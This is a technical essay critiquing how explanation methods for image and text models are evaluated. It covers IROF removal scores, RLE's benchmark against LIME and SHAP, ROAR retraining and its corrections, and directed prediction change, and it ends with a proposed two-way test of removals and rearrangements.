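The IROF score is the average of this area over $N$ images:

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}\left( \frac{f(x_n^{(l)})}{f(x_n^{(0)})} \right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

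Here $x_n^{(l)}$ is image $n$ without its $l$ highest-ranked segments, $L$ is the number of segments, and AOC is the area over the curve. Suppose an image has four segments and a score of 0.80. If removing them in ranked order gives scores of 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.08, the area is 0.65. If the reverse order gives 0.72, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.08, the area is 0.34, so the first ranking is better.

Taking the formula from the original paper is safest. Borisov and Kasneci's version has the same unaltered image in both the numerator and the denominator, which would give every explanation a score of zero. Klotz and colleagues print the area under the curve but still treat higher scores as better, which would reverse the ranking of the methods.

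Rieger and Hansen used 40 images to test whether IROF could distinguish a gradient-based explanation from a random ranking. The paired t-statistic was 5.44, compared with 2.77 for the best older test. But when they filled the segments with black instead of the mean colour, the statistic fell to 1.58, too low to rule out chance. The baseline value, here the fill colour, therefore affects the test as well as the explanations.

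### RLE's benchmark result

Borisov and Kasneci used IROF to compare five rankings on 50 images with a ResNet-50. The table also gives Rieger and Hansen's results for a ResNet-50 on 100 images, converted to the same scale. Sobel is an edge filter that does not use the model.

| Ranking | Borisov and Kasneci | Rieger and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| RLE | 0.434 ± 0.23 | |
| LIME | 0.421 ± 0.19 | 0.667 |
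| SHAP | 0.368 ± 0.24 | |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.211 ± 0.23 | 0.762 |
| Sobel | | 0.756 |
| Random | 0.179 ± 0.18 | 0.655 |

The ± figures are almost certainly standard deviations. If they were standard errors, the scores of individual images would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is implausible when scores normally lie between 0 and 1. Treating the figures as standard deviations gives RLE a standard error of $0.23/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.03, which is more than twice its lead of 0.013 over LIME. Its lead of 0.066 over SHAP is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, so it could also be due to chance. RLE clearly beat Integrated Gradients and the random ranking.

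A paired comparison would be fairer, because all the methods explained the same images and some images are easier than others. But the lead over LIME probably still wouldn't be statistically significant. With these standard deviations, a difference of 0.013 would be significant only if the two methods' scores had a correlation of about 0.99 across images.

The methods also rank differently in the table's two columns. LIME is far ahead of Integrated Gradients in one and far behind it in the other, where LIME barely beats the random ranking and loses to the edge filter. The random rankings scored 0.179 and 0.655, so the two tests can't have had the same settings. One possible reason is the fill colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) shows that filling each segment with its own mean colour hides less from a model than using one colour throughout, especially when the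 segments are small. Whatever the cause, a ranking of methods from one IROF experiment may not hold in another.

The images are another weakness. Borisov and Kasneci describe them as random ImageNet images, but their appendix points to a set of 50 in the SHAP package. According to SHAP's documentation, these are "rough replacements" found through an image search, and their labels may be wrong. Wrong labels would matter if the test tracked the score of the labelled class instead of the score of the class the model chose.

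For text, Borisov and Kasneci show only highlighted sentences and give no scores. Rieger and Hansen left text to future research because it has no natural division into independent segments. The ready-made version of IROF in Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, also works only on images. The benchmark does not test RLE's main innovation, its pair scores, because IROF requires one number for each part of the image.

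### Removal tests favour removal methods

IROF blanks out superpixels just as LIME does, so using IROF to evaluate LIME is close to testing LIME on its own training task. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) makes the related point that a brute-force search for the ranking that does best in a removal test would produce something similar to occlusion.

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Directed Prediction Change*. If a method's attributions for any set of features add up to the exact change in score when baseline values replace those features, then under mild assumptions no other method can do better in a removal test with the same baseline. Integrated Gradients meets this condition for linear models. The plain gradient describes a linear model perfectly, yet it did only marginally better than random attributions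 in the paper's removal test.

A tie with LIME on a removal test, which favors LIME, might not be evidence that rearrangement helps RLE. If RLE redraws every position at random, its copies also lack many patches, so its surrogate learns from removal too, and that alone could explain the tie.

Removal tests also share the problem that convolutional networks can respond to the blanked-out areas themselves. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking random pixels initially lowered the score quite fast compared with masking the pixels explanations ranked highest. A fast drop in the score is therefore weak evidence that the removed pixels were important, particularly if they were scattered across the image.

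### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this problem with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with blanked pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information rather than from unfamiliar inputs.

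When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. After they retrained the model, its accuracy was 63.53%, so most of the original fall had little to do with lost information.

Surprisingly, ROAR also ranked three common methods below a random baseline: gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Two methods that compute gradients over noisy copies of the input did far better. One averages the squares of these gradients, and the other takes the gradients' variance.

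*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives a reason to doubt that ranking. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with strongly negative attributions stay in the image. These pixels are often part of the object, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the object from them.

Negative attributions on the object aren't necessarily mistakes. Suppose a network is choosing between "Labrador" and "golden retriever", with equal scores of 0.5. A patch of fur then adds 1 to the raw output for "Labrador" and 2 to the raw output for "golden retriever". This lowers the Labrador score to 0.27, so the patch gets a negative attribution for "Labrador" even though it is good evidence of a dog.

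Cai and colleagues' main correction is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain. A better explanation should then give higher accuracy. On three small image datasets, Integrated Gradients did worse than random under ROAR but was consistently the best of three methods under the corrected test. Retraining only the network's final layer on 10% of the training data makes the test about 100 times faster.

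The correction fixes a real flaw, but part of the argument for it is circular. Cai and colleagues count it in the correction's favor that Integrated Gradients now ranks first, as theory predicts. But they expect it to rank first because it uses a baseline, and the test fills the removed pixels with that same baseline. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that this distinguished between the methods much less well than ROAR did.

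Other problems affect retraining more generally:

- The retrained network isn't the one that needed explaining. Retraining only the final layer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.
- The positions of the missing pixels can themselves be a clue to the class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes.
- *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. That could help RLE, which gives one number to a whole patch.

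LIME and RLE are hard to test mainly because they take so much compute. Even the version of the test that takes less compute needs explanations for 10% of the training images. For ImageNet, that is about 128,000 images, or 640 million runs of the model at 5,000 runs per explanation. Cai and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods, which need much less compute, so their results don't show how LIME, KernelSHAP or RLE would perform.

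### Checking the direction of the change

Iselborn and colleagues propose a different correction, called directed prediction change, for explanations that describe small changes to the input. Suppose a credit model's score rises with income, and an applicant earns less than average. The gradient correctly gives income a positive attribution. A removal test replaces the applicant's income with the average, so the score rises, which wrongly counts against the explanation.

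Their measure takes account of whether the feature's value went up or down. In simplified form, each step of the test contributes

$$\text{sign}(a_i) \cdot \text{sign}(\Delta x_i) \cdot \Delta f$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution, $\Delta x_i$ is the change in the feature and $\Delta f$ is the change in the score. The result is positive when the score moved in the direction the attribution predicted. The preprint's own definition of the score change has the opposite sign from its worked examples, so anyone implementing the measure should first check that the gradient of a linear model gets a good score.

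With this correction, the gradient did substantially better than the other methods on the linear models, where it is known to be right. The test took 40 runs of the model per explanation, compared with 640 for infidelity, the older measure that compares predicted and actual changes in score.

For neural networks the evidence is weaker. Iselborn and colleagues compared the two measures on hundreds of LIME settings for each of four models. The measures agreed well on two models, showed almost no relationship on a third, and disagreed on the fourth, a network trained on credit data. The researchers blame infidelity for the disagreement, which is plausible, but nobody knows the correct explanation for that network.

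Directed prediction change works best for tables of numbers. Iselborn and colleagues found it less accurate for images, where one step alters many pixels in different directions. It can't compare LIME with RLE, because moving a patch is neither an increase nor a decrease. It would suit OrdShap's position scores, because a token can move earlier or later and each check takes only one extra run.

### Models with known answers

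When an explanation poorly matches a human-drawn outline of the object, either the explanation is wrong or the model is using something outside the outline, and the comparison doesn't show which. Cedro and Chlebus found cases where a model was highly accurate even though its explanations had close to zero precision when measured against such outlines.

It is better to build a model whose rule is known. The artificial sequences that Hill and colleagues used for OrdShap are one example. For images, a developer could paste a red square and a blue square onto ordinary photographs, each inside one patch of the grid, and train a network to follow a simple rule about them. Three rules would test different abilities:

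| Rule for a positive label | What LIME should show | What RLE should show |
|---|---|---|
| The red square is present | The red square matters | The red square matters, but only if some copies lack it |
| The two squares touch | Both squares matter, but not why | A high score for the red–blue pair |
| The red square is left of the blue one | Both squares matter, but not why | No useful score for the pair, because RLE ignores direction |

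The developer should first confirm that the network follows the rule on new photographs, including ones that break any accidental link between the background and the label. An explanation method that succeeds on such a simple network may still fail on a real one, but failure on the simple network would be a good reason to reject the method.

### A two-way test

Since no explanation is faithful on every neighbourhood, a fair comparison should test each method on both kinds of change. Hill and colleagues did some of this in their tests of OrdShap. The following procedure extends the idea to LIME, KernelSHAP and RLE:

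1. Give every method the same parts, such as a 6 by 6 grid or single words, and the same number of model runs. Otherwise the result may reflect the size of the parts instead of the kind of perturbation.
2. Make about 400 new copies of each input that no method used for fitting. In half of them, remove a random selection of parts. In the other half, shuffle a random selection, using each part exactly once.
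3. Predict the model's score for each copy with each surrogate, and report $R^2$ and the typical error separately for removals and rearrangements. LIME's surrogate gives every shuffled copy the same prediction, so its $R^2$ there can't be above zero. If its typical error is also small, arrangement hardly matters to the model.
4. Test the rankings too, since many users see nothing else. Remove the top 10%, 20% and 30% of the parts and record the fall in the score. Then start again from the original, shuffle those same parts among themselves, and record how far the score moves in either direction.
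5. Do the same with random rankings and, for images, with an edge filter. The random parts should be about as spread out as the top-ranked ones, because scattered patches create more artificial edges.
6. Repeat the removals with a second baseline value, such as a fixed colour if the first was each part's own mean.
7. Run each explanation with five random seeds and average the results for each input. Then compare the methods input by input, with a standard error based on the number of inputs, not the number of copies or seeds.

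The number of inputs a test needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the scores vary as much as in RLE's benchmark and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 60 images would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.05. Detecting RLE's lead of 0.013 over LIME would take about 900 images.

If LIME does better on removals and RLE on rearrangements, the choice depends on what the user wants to know. The case for RLE would be much stronger if it matched LIME on removals and also beat the random ranking on rearrangements. If RLE beats the random ranking only on removals, its attributions probably come from the patches that its copies lose, and LIME or KernelSHAP would measure the same thing more directly.
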